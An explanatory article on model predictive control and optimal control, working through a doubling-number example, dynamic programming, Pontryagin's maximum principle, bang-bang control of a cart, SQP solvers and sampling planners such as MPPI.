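# Model predictive control and optimal control: search inside a feedback loop

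## What does a controller that plans do at each step?

Model predictive control (MPC) steers a system, such as a refinery column, a building's heating or a robot, by making a new plan at every step. The controller contains a mathematical model of the system. At regular intervals, it takes in the system's current state, uses the model to find the sequence of future adjustments with the lowest predicted cost, and makes only the first adjustment. It then repeats the whole calculation from whatever state the system has reached. MPC belongs to optimal control, the branch of mathematics that studies how to choose actions over time to minimize their total cost.

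The *state* of a system is the set of facts that, together with future inputs, determine its future in the model. *Model predictive control for renewable energy systems* (Frison, De Schutter and Diehl, 2023) gives typical examples. A race car's state is its position, orientation and velocities, and a building's state is the temperatures of its rooms and of the layers of its walls. The wall temperatures are included because two rooms at 20 °C will soon differ if one has colder walls. An *input*, or action, is what the controller sets at each step, such as the car's pedal and steering wheel or the heater's power. The *model* is the rule that predicts the next state from the current state and the input.

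A household thermostat works by *feedback*, or in closed loop, meaning that each input depends on the sensor readings so far. It compares the room's temperature with a *setpoint*, the target it has to hold, and heats when the reading is too low. A timer that runs the boiler from six to eight every morning works in *open loop*, because its sequence of inputs is fixed whatever happens. Unlike the timer, the thermostat adjusts to the weather, but it has no model, so it responds to an open window only once the room has cooled.

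A driver who sees a bend ahead slows down before reaching it, without waiting for an error, then looks again and corrects. MathWorks (2018), a maker of engineering software, introduces MPC with the example of a driver keeping a car in its lane, who can plan because she knows how the car behaves. MPC looks ahead like the driver and measures again at every step like the thermostat.

### The cycle

1. Measure the state, or estimate it from the measurements available.
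2. Search over sequences of inputs in the model for the one with the lowest predicted cost.
3. Apply the first input of that sequence to the real system.
4. Discard the rest, or shift it forward by one step and use it as the starting guess for the next search, which engineers call a *warm start*.
5. Wait for the next measurement and begin again.

Sensors rarely measure the whole state (few buildings have thermometers inside the walls), so for the first step most controllers need an estimator, a program that infers the missing quantities from the model and the readings. For the third step, *Model Predictive Control* (Frank, 2018) describes controllers that apply the first few inputs of the plan before measuring again. This reduces sensing and computation, but the system runs without correction in the meantime.

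The second step needs a precise statement of what "lowest predicted cost" means. Grüne, in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, sets it out as a problem with a finite number of unknowns. Choose the inputs u(0), u(1), …, u(N−1) so as to minimise

J = ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + ℓ(x(1), u(1)) + … + ℓ(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + F(x(N))

subject to

x(j+1) = f(x(j), u(j)), with every u(j) in U, every x(j) in X, and x(N) in X₀.

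Here x(0) is the state just measured, x(j) is the state predicted j steps from now, and f is the model that makes the prediction. The function ℓ is the *stage cost*, a penalty on the state and input at one step. It might add up the distance from a setpoint and the fuel burnt. N is the *horizon*, the number of future steps the controller considers. This window stays N steps long and moves forward each time the controller acts, so the method is also called *receding-horizon* control. F is the *terminal cost*, a penalty on the state in which the plan ends. It stands for everything beyond the horizon, though many controllers leave it out.

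The sets U, X and X₀ express limits. For example, a valve cannot open beyond fully open, a reactor must stay below some temperature, and the designer may require every plan to end in a safe region. Industrial controllers treat some limits as hard and others as soft. A plan may cross a soft limit, but it is penalized for doing so. Soft limits are useful because, as Qin and Badgwell (2003) point out in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, a large disturbance can push a plant to where no plan satisfies every hard limit on its outputs, and the search then has no plan to return.

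### A number that doubles

The smallest useful example has a state that is a single number x. At each step x doubles, and the controller adds an input u of its choosing:

x' = 2x + u

where x' is the next value of x. The aim is to bring x to zero, and the stage cost is x² + u², so that error and effort count equally.

If the controller does nothing, x doubles at every step. Starting from x = 1, it reaches 1,024 after ten steps, at a total cost of 349,525 for those steps. Starting closer to zero only delays this, because any error, however small, doubles until it is large.

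Now give the controller a horizon of 2, with no limits and no terminal cost. The quantity to minimise is

J = x(0)² + u(0)² + x(1)² + u(1)²

with x(0) = 1. The second input, u(1), can change only x(2), which lies beyond the horizon and costs nothing, so its best value is 0. The model gives x(1) = 2 + u(0). That leaves one unknown:

J = 1 + u(0)² + (2 + u(0))² = 3 + 2(u(0) + 1)²

The squared term is never negative and vanishes at u(0) = −1, so that is the best first input. A few candidates show the trade-off:

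| First input u(0) | Predicted next state x(1) | Predicted total cost J |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| −1 | 1 | 3 |
| −1.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| −2 | 0 | 5 |

Cancelling the error immediately with an input of −2 has the same total cost over two steps as applying no input. The best plan is an input of −1 followed by 0.

The controller applies −1, and if the model is right the new state is 2 − 1 = 1. The next input in the old plan is 0, which would let x double. Instead of applying it, the controller measures x = 1, solves the same problem again and applies −1. x therefore stays at 1, at a cost of 2 per step. This is far better than letting x double, but the short horizon keeps x from moving toward zero. With a horizon of 3, the first input would be −1.5, and x would halve at every step.

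The same algebra from any other starting state x gives a best first input of −x. Suppose a disturbance leaves the state at 1.2 where the model predicted 1. The controller applies −1.2, which holds x at 1.2. Running the rest of the old plan in open loop would have let x grow to 2.4. A rule that gives an input for every state is called a *policy*, and the controller follows the policy u = −x even though nobody programmed it in. Keviczky (2006) points out in *Receding Horizon Control* that solving the planning problem afresh at each state defines a policy implicitly, even when no one writes it down. For a plant with hundreds of variables, writing the policy down may be impossible in practice, but solving the problem for the current state is feasible.

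*Model Predictive Control & Test-Time Scaling*, lecture notes by Swamy, Michael and colleagues (2025), states that planning again is valuable only when the next state differs from the one the controller expected. The doubling number is a counterexample to that claim as worded. The model was exact and the state was as expected, but the second search still replaced a 0 with a −1 because its window included a step that the first had left out. The claim does hold if the terminal cost is exactly the value function, which gives the lowest total future cost attainable from each state. The plan then already accounts for everything beyond its end, so a second search can't improve it in a perfectly predictable system. Practical controllers seldom have an exact value function.

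### From a paper of 1963 to refineries and robots

Grüne credits the idea to A. I. Propoi, who published it in 1963, and says others reinvented it several times later in the 1960s. Lee and Markus's 1967 optimal control textbook describes nearly the whole cycle, in which the controller measures the state, very rapidly computes an open-loop plan, uses the first portion of it for a short time, and then measures again. Computers of the day were too slow to compute the plan that quickly.

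An earlier form of optimal control needs no search while the system runs. In the early 1960s, Rudolf Kalman and his co-workers solved the infinite-horizon planning problem for linear systems with quadratic costs, and their solution is a fixed formula. It suited aerospace, where engineers could derive accurate models from physics, but it was little used in chemical plants. Qin and Badgwell give several reasons, including that the theory generally did not handle limits on inputs and states, even though a plant is often most profitable when it runs at several limits at once. They suspect that culture mattered more, because the engineers and technicians in those plants either had never encountered the theory or thought it impractical.

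So industry built its own method. Engineers at Shell Oil began using a first version in 1973. In France, Jacques Richalet and colleagues described theirs at a conference in 1976 and in a journal article in 1978. They had applied it to a refinery column, a power plant's steam generator and a PVC plant, and reported gains of $150,000 a year from the refinery column and energy savings of $220,000 a year from two columns in the PVC plant. Charles Cutler and Brian Ramaker of Shell presented their "dynamic matrix control" in 1979 and 1980. Richalet's group explained that holding a temperature steadier is worth little in itself, but saves money by letting the operator move the setpoint closer to a limit without crossing it. It also helped that some of these processes needed a new input only every few minutes or even hours, which gave a 1970s computer time to finish the search.

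By the end of 1999, vendors had reported more than 4,600 MPC applications to Qin and Badgwell, and 67% of the classified ones were in refining. The count is rough because each vendor decided what counted as one application, and the survey left out much of what companies had built in-house. The largest controller in the survey handled 603 outputs and 283 inputs at an olefins plant. In 2019, the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC, 2019) asked its industry committee of about 80 people which techniques had a high impact in industry. MPC got 62%, and the PID controller, a simple feedback device that reacts to the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change, got 91%. These figures reflect the opinions of control specialists and don't measure how widely each technique is used.

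Faster computers have since made the method practical for systems where computing an answer cannot take minutes. Swamy and colleagues call it a basic building block of most modern robotics systems. They describe it as "lazy" in the programming sense, because it computes what to do in a state only once the robot is in that state.

### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control*, a 2019 essay by Abram Demski, distinguishes two kinds of optimization. *Selection* generates options, evaluates them and outputs one. His example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly makes random changes to a candidate solution, keeping those that improve it and, early on, some that make it worse. It can try any option at any time, a bad trial wastes only computing time, and only the final output counts. *Control* steers a single course of events. A heat-seeking missile uses sensor readings to adjust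 its course, but it flies only one path. Each turn affects the result, changes which paths remain open and cannot be undone.

A controller that searches does both, one inside the other. In the doubling example, the search gave the input 0 a cost of 5 without the real x ever becoming 2, and it could have tried a thousand more inputs without affecting the real system. Then the controller applied −1, and the real x took one next value. In *A Quasi-Infinite Horizon Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Scheme with Guaranteed Stability*, Chen and Allgöwer (1998) mark this separation by putting a bar over every quantity inside the controller's model, which evolves in "fictitious time", but not over the real quantities.

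Demski sees the same arrangement in chess programs, and observes that putting search inside the controller is the best known way to build a very powerful controller. He is unsure whether his distinction sorts kinds of system or only ways of analysing them. Either way, we can judge a controller as a selector, by whether it finds the plan that scores best in its model, or as a controller, by whether the real system ends up where it should. The horizon-2 controller meets the first standard, since no two-step plan from x = 1 has a cost below 3, but it fails the second, since it leaves x at 1 for as long as it runs.

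## How is the best sequence of actions computed?

With a horizon of 2, the doubling example had one unknown, which could be found with a line of algebra. Longer horizons need a method because the number of candidate sequences multiplies with every step, so ten possible inputs over twenty steps make 10²⁰ sequences. Mathematicians developed two approaches in the 1950s. *Dynamic programming*, from the United States, works backwards from the end of the plan and produces a policy, which gives the best input for every state. *Pontryagin's maximum principle*, from the Soviet Union, gives conditions that an optimal trajectory from one particular starting state must satisfy, and usually yields a schedule of inputs for that start alone. A typical MPC solver also computes a schedule for one start, using derivatives to improve a rough plan.

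### Working backwards

In a textbook on optimal control, Liberzon (2011) compares two ways of finding the lowest-cost plan for a system with a finite number of states and inputs. The naive way follows every sequence of inputs forward from the current state, adds up the costs and keeps the sequence with the lowest total. The alternative works backward from the end. For each state the system could be in with one step to go, it finds the last input with the lowest cost and records that cost for the state. It then moves back one step. For each state and each input, it adds the stage cost to the cost recorded for the state that the input leads to, and it keeps the smallest total for each state. It repeats this until it reaches the first step.

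With M inputs and N steps, the forward method adds up the costs of M^N sequences, each N steps long. With S states, the backward method needs about S × M × N additions. For ten inputs, twenty steps and a thousand states, the backward method needs about 200,000 additions and the forward method about 2 × 10²¹. The backward method also finds a policy for every step instead of a plan for one starting state.

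The backward method drops most plans before tracing them back to the start, and the *principle of optimality* justifies this. Richard Bellman's *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954) states that, in any process of successive decisions, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal for the state that the first decisions produced, whatever those were. If the fastest drive from Paris to Rome passes through Turin, its second part is the fastest drive from Turin to Rome, since a faster one would shorten the whole trip. The argument requires the state to contain everything that matters for the future. If the car might run out of fuel, the state has to include the fuel level as well as the location. Liberzon calls the principle almost trivial in hindsight and traces it to Jacob Bernoulli, who used it in 1697 to find the curve of fastest descent. He credits Bellman with seeing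 how much one could do by studying the lowest cost from all states at once.

The numbers beside the states are the values of the value function, V. If the process has no end and the model and costs never change, V depends only on the state, and it satisfies *Bellman's equation*:

V(x) = minimum over u of [ ℓ(x, u) + V(f(x, u)) ]

The lowest total cost from state x, written V(x), is the minimum over inputs u of the cost of one step plus V at the next state. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) explains that a policy is optimal if it picks an input that achieves this minimum at every state. A controller with the exact V would therefore need to look only one step ahead.

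Bellman argued that the older approach of optimizing over whole sequences came from "a demand for too much information". Someone who knows what to do in the present state doesn't yet need to know what to do later. MPC still computes whole sequences, because a rule that gives the action for every state is often impractical to compute.

### The doubling number, solved

The doubling number, x' = 2x + u with stage cost x² + u², is an exception because the rule that gives the best input for every state is short. With one step to go, the best input is 0, as before, so the lowest cost is x².

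Now suppose that the lowest cost with some number of steps to go is Px², where P is a number. With one more step to go, the controller has to minimize

x² + u² + P(2x + u)²

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u + P(2x + u) = 0, so the best input is

u = −2Px / (1 + P)

Substituting this input back into the sum gives a lowest cost of

(1 + 4P/(1 + P)) x²

This is again a number times x². Each step backwards replaces P with 1 + 4P/(1 + P), starting from P = 1:

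| Steps to go | P | Best input now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −x |
| 3 | 4 | −1.5x |
| 4 | 4.2 | −1.6x |
| 5 | 4.231 | −1.615x |
| No end | 4.236 | −1.618x |

The rows for two and three steps are the controllers with horizons of 2 and 3 from the previous section. For the last row, P has to stay the same from one step to the next:

P = 1 + 4P/(1 + P), or P² − 4P − 1 = 0

The solutions are 2 + √5 and 2 − √5. The second is negative, but a sum of squares cannot be, so P ≈ 4.236 and u ≈ −1.618x. This policy multiplies x by about 0.382 at every step, and its total cost from x = 1 over an infinite horizon is about 4.236. The horizon-2 controller holds x at 1, and its accumulated cost exceeds that total at the third step.

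The controller can now choose the best of infinitely many sequences of actions, each infinitely long, with one multiplication per step and no search.

The same derivation works for any linear model with a quadratic cost, and it gives the *linear-quadratic regulator*, the fixed formula of Kalman and his co-workers. With several state variables, P becomes a symmetric matrix (a table of numbers), and the condition that P stays the same becomes a Riccati equation. The policy then multiplies the state by a fixed matrix.

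The formula doesn't account for limits on the input. Suppose the input in the doubling example has to stay between −1 and 1. At x = 0.8 the formula gives −1.29, which the controller can't apply. At x = 1 the strongest allowed input only holds x where it is, and if x is above 1, it grows whatever the controller does. The total cost is infinite when x is 1 or more, so the value function is no longer Px².

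### Why a grid becomes too large

When no formula exists, the backward method can still run on a grid. The designer picks, say, 100 values for each state variable, computes V at every grid point, and interpolates when a step lands between points. For a cart on a rail, whose state is a position and a velocity, the grid has 10,000 points and the calculation is easy.

A drone's state has twelve variables: three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. A grid with 100 values for each variable has 10²⁴ points, and storing one eight-byte number at each point would take eight trillion terabytes. A grid with only ten values per variable would be too coarse for accurate flight, yet it would still have 10¹² points to compute at every step backwards. The linear-quadratic regulator needs only 78 distinct numbers to describe V for a system of this size, because the shape of V is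 known in advance.

This growth is the *curse of dimensionality*. Bellman's 1954 paper describes a similar "price of excessive dimensionality", which refers to the number of decisions in a sequence. Dynamic programming removes that problem because its work grows only in proportion to the number of steps, but the work still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Engineers reduce the burden by learning an approximate V from data or, for small problems, by storing a policy as a table. MPC avoids the grid by planning only from the system's current state.

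### A price on the state

Pontryagin's principle also concerns a single starting state. Its usual form is in continuous time, where the state changes at a rate f(x, u) and cost builds up at a rate ℓ(x, u). The principle adds a *costate*, p, with one component for each state variable. Each component measures the rate at which the remaining cost would fall as that state variable increased. Liberzon compares it to the economists' "shadow price", the amount someone would pay for a little more of a resource.

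These prices enter a quantity called the Hamiltonian:

H = p · f(x, u) − ℓ(x, u)

The first term is the value, at current prices, of the change in the state that the input produces. The second is the cost of producing it. Leaving aside some degenerate cases, the principle states that for every optimal trajectory there are prices p(t) such that

1. at each moment, the optimal input gives the largest H of all the inputs allowed;
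2. the state follows the model, and each price changes at a rate of minus the derivative of H with respect to its state variable;
3. H stays at zero throughout, if the finishing time is free and neither the model nor the cost rate depends on time.

The first condition replaces a choice among whole schedules with a separate choice at each moment, which is possible because the costates already contain the information about the future.

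A discrete-step version of this calculation works for the doubling number. At x = 1, the value function 4.236x² has a slope of 8.472, so the price of x is −8.472, which is negative because increasing x increases the cost. The best input takes x to 0.382, where the price is −3.236. Any change in the input changes that next state by the same amount, and the input's own cost, u², changes at a rate of 2u. At the best input, this rate equals the price at the next state, so 2u = −3.236 and u = −1.618, as before. The controller did not have to compare whole sequences to find this input, but it did need the right price.

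The main difficulty is finding the right costates, one for each state variable, because the state is known at the start but the conditions on the costates often apply at the end. If the final state is free and there is no terminal cost, the costates must all be zero at the end of the plan. If the final state is fixed, the final costates are free, and the solver has to find initial costates that bring the system to its target. For the drone, this means solving 24 ordinary differential equations, twelve for the state and twelve for the costates, with some conditions at each end. This is difficult but far more practical than using a grid of 10²⁴ points. In continuous time, Bellman's equation becomes a partial differential equation, and Liberzon finds the maximum principle easier to use on many problems where that equation is intractable.

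The maximum principle's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a trajectory can satisfy them without being optimal. The input depends on the costate as well as the state, so the solution is generally a schedule of inputs for one starting state, not a policy.

### The fastest way to move a cart

A cart stands at rest 4 m from its target. Its motor can accelerate or brake it at up to 1 m/s², and it has to stop at the target as soon as possible. Engineers call this system a double integrator, because integrating the input twice gives the position.

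Put the target at position 0 and the cart at −4, and let v be its velocity and u its acceleration. The cost is the time taken, so ℓ = 1 and the Hamiltonian is

H = p₁v + p₂u − 1

where p₁ is the price of position and p₂ the price of velocity. Only the term p₂u depends on the input. To make it as large as possible, u must be +1 when p₂ is positive and −1 when p₂ is negative, so the cart always uses full acceleration or full braking. Engineers call such control *bang-bang*.

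The second condition implies that the optimal input switches at most once. Position does not appear in H, so p₁ is constant. The velocity costate p₂ changes at a rate of −p₁, so its graph is a straight line, which can cross zero at most once. p₂ cannot be zero the whole time, because p₁ would then be zero too and H would be −1 instead of 0.

The cart starts and ends at rest, so it must brake for as long as it accelerates. Accelerating for t seconds covers t²/2 metres, and braking for t seconds covers the same distance, for a total of t² metres. Covering 4 m therefore requires t = 2, so the cart accelerates for 2 s, reaches 2 m/s at the halfway point, and brakes for 2 s. Romano and Curti (2019), in *Analytic Solution of the Time-Optimal Control of a Double Integrator*, give a full proof for any starting position and velocity, and note that the optimal schedule is unique.

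At the start v = 0 and u = 1, so H = 0 requires p₂ = 1. p₂ falls to zero at 2 s, so p₁ = ½. Starting slightly closer to the target would therefore save half a second per metre, and a slight push at the start would save one second for each metre per second of extra speed. The time saved by extra speed falls to zero by the time the cart has to brake.

The schedule works only if nothing disturbs the cart. If a bump after 1 s cuts the cart's speed from 1 m/s to 0.5 m/s and the cart keeps to the schedule, it ends 1.5 m short of the target, rolling backwards at 0.5 m/s.

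For this system, the schedule can become a feedback rule. Braking from a speed v takes v²/2 metres, so an approaching cart should start to brake when exactly that distance remains. For approaches from either side, the condition is

position = −½ v|v|

which defines the *switching curve*. When the position is less than −½ v|v|, the rule applies +1, and when it is greater, −1. On the curve, the cart brakes all the way to the target. From −4 m at rest, this rule reproduces the schedule of 2 s and 2 s. After the bump, it keeps accelerating until about 2.4 s and stops at the target after 4.3 s. Liberzon points out that this conversion is unusual. Here the prices drop out of the answer, whereas in general the maximum principle leaves them in it.

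In practice, the rule can make the input switch back and forth very fast, which engineers call chattering. The course page *Time-optimal control* simulates the rule for a cart that starts at position 1 with velocity 1. The input switches after about 2.2 s, as the theory predicts, but starts chattering at about 3.5 s, as the cart nears its target. Tiny errors put the cart alternately on either side of the curve, and the rule applies full force each time.

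On the switching curve, no single number gives the value of extra velocity, because the slope of the value function changes abruptly there. Suppose the cart is 2 m from the target and should be moving at 2 m/s. If it is 0.1 m/s too slow, it loses about a thousandth of a second, but if it is 0.1 m/s too fast, it overshoots, has to come back, and loses a full second. Such breaks in slope are common, according to Liberzon, and dynamic programming in continuous time had no rigorous theory that allowed for them until the early 1980s.

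Full force is not always best. Liberzon gives an example with two state variables, a and b, where a changes at rate b² − 1 and b changes at rate u, the input. The task is to go from a = 1, b = 0 to a = 0, b = 0 as fast as possible. The best input is zero throughout, because moving b away from 0 makes a fall more slowly. The costate of b, which measures how a small change in b affects the shortest time, is then also zero throughout, so every input gives the same H and the first condition does not determine the input.

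### What the solver does between measurements

MPC solvers usually turn the trajectory into a finite list of numbers first, instead of solving the costate equations directly. *MATMPC* (2018), which describes a software toolbox for MPC with nonlinear models, lists the predicted states x(0), …, x(N) and the inputs u(0), …, u(N−1), and requires each state to follow from the previous state and input. For a drone with twelve state variables, four inputs and a horizon of 20, the list has 332 numbers. An extra state variable adds only 21 more, but it would make a grid with 100 points per variable 100 times larger.

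If the model is linear, the cost quadratic and the limits linear, the problem is a *quadratic program*, which reliable algorithms can solve. These algorithms handle the limits that the linear-quadratic regulator leaves out. For the doubling number at x = 0.8 with a horizon of 3, the best plan without limits is −1.2, −0.4, 0. If inputs have to stay between −1 and 1, the best plan becomes −1, −0.6, 0, with the first input at its limit and the second making up part of the difference.

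Most real models are nonlinear. A common method for them is *sequential quadratic programming* (SQP), which *Parallel Shooting Sequential Quadratic Programming for Nonlinear MPC Problems* (2023) describes as a loop:

1. Start from a guess at the whole trajectory, usually a warm start from the previous plan.
2. Replace the model with a linear approximation around that trajectory, and the cost with a quadratic one.
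3. Solve the resulting quadratic program for the best correction.
4. Add all or part of the correction to the trajectory, and repeat from the second step until the corrections become negligible.

Adding only part of the correction is a precaution, since the approximations are good only near the current guess. The solver also computes a multiplier for each model equation, which measures how much the optimal cost would change if that equation shifted slightly. These multipliers are the costate, apart from a sign convention.

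The model can compute the states from the inputs, so the list could contain the inputs alone. Engineers call that version *single shooting* and a common version that includes the states *multiple shooting*. *Model Predictive Control with Environment Adaptation for Legged Locomotion* (2021), which applies MPC to walking robots, prefers multiple shooting because it lets the solver start from a guess at the states too, which typically helps with unstable systems. With the doubling number, for example, a change of 0.001 in the first input changes the last state by 524 over 20 steps. A small error in the guessed inputs therefore produces a trajectory far from the intended one, and a linear approximation around it is of little use. With the states in the list, the solver can start from a sensible trajectory that does not quite obey the model and correct the mismatches as it iterates.

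A robot may have only milliseconds to compute its plan. *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control of Robotic Systems with Control Lyapunov Functions* (2020) observes that there is often time for just one pass of the SQP loop per control step. One pass works because successive problems are similar, so the plan can keep improving from one control step to the next. The *real-time iteration* scheme also relies on this similarity. *Reinforcement Learning Based on Real-Time Iteration NMPC* (2020) explains that the controller prepares the quadratic program before the new measurement arrives, then solves it once and applies the input. The solver closely follows the best plan as the state changes, without fully completing a search. The walking-robot study adds that this makes the delay between measurement and action very short, although preparing the next program takes longer.

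### The best plan nearby

A solver that improves a plan by small corrections stops when no small correction helps. It has then found a *local* optimum, which may not be the best possible plan, the *global* optimum.

Suppose a robot must reach a point 10 m straight ahead, and a wall halfway there extends 3 m to the left of its path and 1 m to the right. The shortest path around the left end is 11.7 m long, and the shortest around the right end is 10.2 m. If the first guess passes on the left, the solver shortens that path to 11.7 m and stops, because any small change would lengthen the path or run it into the wall. A warm start, which begins each new search from the previous solution, saves time but also keeps the robot on the left. One remedy is to start from several guesses and compare the results.

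Dynamic programming on a fine grid of the floor would find the path on the right, because it computes the cost from every position. Pontryagin's conditions would not show which path is best, since Liberzon notes that local optima satisfy them too. This difficulty does not arise in *convex* problems, where every local optimum is global. The quadratic programs of linear MPC are convex as long as the cost does not curve downward in any direction, which is one reason engineers like linear models even for plants that are not quite linear.

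Derivatives also help little when an input can take only separate values, such as a pump that is either on or off, because the input can't be adjusted slightly. Bertsekas notes that such problems may need mixed-integer programming, a slower search that has to choose among combinations of settings. Other planners use no derivatives and instead try random sequences of actions.

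## How do planners that sample action sequences at random work?

A sampling planner draws many input sequences at random, runs each one through the model, and uses the resulting costs to decide what to do. Engineers call each run a *rollout*. The planner needs no derivatives, so the model can include abrupt events, such as a foot striking the ground, and the cost can jump when a robot hits a wall. The rollouts don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor can compute thousands at once.

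Three methods are common. Random shooting keeps the best sequence. The cross-entropy method repeatedly draws new samples near the best few. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) averages all the samples, giving more weight to those with lower cost.

### The three algorithms

*Random shooting* has three steps:

1. Draw K sequences of inputs, for example by choosing every input uniformly within its limits.
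2. Run each sequence through the model from the current state and add up its cost.
3. Return the sequence with the lowest cost.

This works for short plans with few inputs, but random draws cannot cover the 10²⁰ sequences of the twenty-step example in the previous section.

The *cross-entropy method* uses the results of one round to choose where to sample in the next:

1. Start with a normal distribution for every input in the plan, each with a mean and a standard deviation.
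2. Draw K sequences and compute their costs.
3. Keep the best few, perhaps a tenth of them.
4. Set the means and standard deviations to those of the sequences kept.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, then return the final mean or the best sequence found.

*MPPI* usually makes a single update at each control step:

1. Warm-start from the previous plan, filling the place left empty at the end, often with a zero.
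2. Draw K sequences by adding normally distributed noise to that plan.
3. Run each sequence through the model and compute its cost, J.
4. Give each sequence a weight of exp(−J/λ), then scale the weights so that they add up to 1.
5. Return the weighted average of the sequences.

The *temperature* λ has the same units as the cost. A sequence whose cost is λ higher than another's gets 37% of the other's weight. At a high temperature, all the samples get almost equal weight, and as λ approaches zero, the best sample gets all of it. Pan, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Feedback Sampling for Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control*, note that the update then amounts to keeping the best sequence, as random shooting does.

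The designer also chooses the sample count K and the *spread*, the standard deviation of the noise. More samples make the result less random but take longer to compute. A wide spread lets the planner find plans unlike the old one, though more of the samples will be poor. Random shooting and the cross-entropy method can use a warm start too.

### Four samples

Suppose the doubling number is at x = 1 and the horizon is 2, with no terminal cost. The best second input is 0, so the planner samples only the first input. It draws 0, −0.5, −1.25 and −2, whose costs are 5, 3.5, 3.125 and 5.

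Random shooting returns −1.25. The cross-entropy method, keeping the best two, averages −0.5 and −1.25 to get −0.875. It also narrows the spread from 0.76, the standard deviation of the four samples, to 0.375 for the next round. MPPI with λ = 1 returns −0.953:

| Method | First input | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random shooting | −1.25 | 3.125 |
| Cross-entropy method, one round | −0.875 | 3.031 |
| MPPI, λ = 1 | −0.953 | 3.004 |
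| Exact optimum | −1 | 3 |

None of the four samples had the value −0.953, which has a lower cost than any of them. The samples lie on both sides of the optimum, so their errors partly cancel.

The temperature determines how many samples contribute. A common measure of this is the *effective sample size*, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals K if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single sample has all the weight.

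| First input | Weight at λ = 0.1 | Weight at λ = 1 | Weight at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 7.7% | 22.9% |
| −0.5 | 2.3% | 34.5% | 26.6% |
| −1.25 | 97.7% | 50.2% | 27.6% |
| −2 | 0% | 7.7% | 22.9% |
| MPPI's output | −1.233 | −0.953 | −0.936 |
| Effective sample size | 1.05 | 2.6 | 3.97 |

At λ = 10 the costs barely affect the planner's output. The output is still close to −1, but only because these four samples happen to be centred near −1.

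### Averaging two good routes

Averaging can also turn good plans into a bad one. The robot in the previous section had to reach a point 10 m ahead. Halfway there, a wall extends 3 m to the left of the straight line to that point and 1 m to the right. Suppose the robot moves forward at a constant rate, each input sets its sideways movement, and the cost is the length of the path. One sample passes 10 cm beyond the left end of the wall and has a cost of 11.77. Another passes 10 cm beyond the right end and has a cost of 10.24.

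With λ = 1, the weights are 18% and 82%. Averaging the inputs also averages the paths, and the average path meets the wall 0.35 m to the right of the straight line to the target, so the robot crashes. Giving zero weight to every sample that hits the wall wouldn't prevent this, because the planner never checks whether the average path hits the wall.

A temperature of 0.1 puts almost all the weight on the shorter route, so the robot gets past. If the two routes were equally long, their weights would be equal at every temperature. Fiedler and Borghi (2026), in *Semi-global Convergence and Finite-Sample Error Bounds for Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, describe this problem with equally good optima as well known, and their theory covers only problems with a single best plan. The cross-entropy method can fail in the same way if it keeps sequences from both routes and returns their mean.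 Random shooting cannot fail this way because it returns one of the sequences it tested.

Limits on the inputs themselves cause less trouble. If a motor accepts any input from −1 to 1, the average of several allowed inputs is also allowed. This property is called convexity, and the set of paths that avoid a wall doesn't have it.

### MPPI as gradient descent

Fazlyab, Sharifi and Wang (2026) prove in *Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Preconditioned Gradient Descent* that, with infinitely many samples and a fixed spread, MPPI's update is exactly a gradient step on a smoothed version of the cost. MPPI is therefore more closely related than it seems to the solvers that improve a plan by following derivatives.

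For a plan with one input u, let μ be the centre of the samples and σ their spread. The smoothed cost, which physicists would call a free energy, is

F(μ) = −λ log E[exp(−J(u)/λ)]

where E is the average over all the inputs u that the planner might draw. F(μ) depends on the costs all around μ, with low costs counting most.

The derivation takes three steps.

1. Write w(u) for the weight exp(−J(u)/λ). In the average E[w(u)], only the probability of drawing u depends on μ. For a normal distribution, the derivative of that probability with respect to μ is the probability itself times (u − μ)/σ².

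2. The slope of F is therefore

   F′(μ) = −λ E[w(u)(u − μ)] / (σ² E[w(u)]) = −(λ/σ²)(m − μ)

   where m = E[w(u)u] / E[w(u)] is the weighted average of the inputs, which is what MPPI returns.

3. Rearranging gives

   m = μ − (σ²/λ) F′(μ)

The last line is a step of gradient descent, which starts at μ and moves against the slope by a distance proportional to the slope. With many inputs, F′ becomes a vector of slopes, the gradient, and σ² becomes the covariance matrix of the noise, which rescales the gradient. A matrix used this way is called a *preconditioner*.

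In the doubling example, J = 3 + 2(u + 1)². With μ = 0, σ = 1 and λ = 1, the smoothed cost is

F(μ) = 3.805 + 0.4(μ + 1)²

This is a shallower bowl than J, with its lowest point in the same place. Its slope at 0 is 0.8, so the update moves from 0 to −0.8. A second update would give −0.96.

The F that Fazlyab and colleagues choose makes the algebra work, and it is also the minimum of an objective the planner could reach if it were free to choose any new sampling distribution. That objective is the expected cost under the new distribution plus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution is from the old. The best choice is the old distribution reweighted by exp(−J/λ).

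With finitely many samples, the weighted average is a slightly biased estimate of m that varies from one draw to the next. Even without this error, a step can overshoot. Fazlyab and colleagues show that every full step lowers F if the allowed plans fit within a region of diameter D and the variance of the noise is at least D²/12 in every direction.

This condition is demanding. For one input between −1 and 1, D is 2, so the spread must be at least 0.58. For twenty such inputs, D² is 80, so the spread must be at least 2.6. At that spread, fewer than one sample in ten billion would fall within all the limits. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and smaller steps can be safe with a narrower spread.

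The result also suggests repeating the update before acting, as with any other gradient method. Fazlyab and colleagues steered a simulated car at constant speed through obstacles, using 1,024 samples per update. Going from one update to ten cut the average cost from 26.14 to 23.85 but nearly tripled the running time. Five updates achieved most of that improvement. These figures are averages over only three random seeds.

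### Is it still "generate and test"?

Random shooting generates candidates, tests them all and returns one of them, so "generate and test" describes it accurately. The cross-entropy method also generates and tests candidates, but it uses the results to decide where to sample the next ones. MPPI generates and tests rollouts too, but it uses the results to estimate a direction in which to move the old plan, and it returns the moved plan untested. MPPI therefore doesn't quite fit Demski's definition of selection, in which the output is one of the options evaluated. As in selection, though, a bad sample wastes only computing time.

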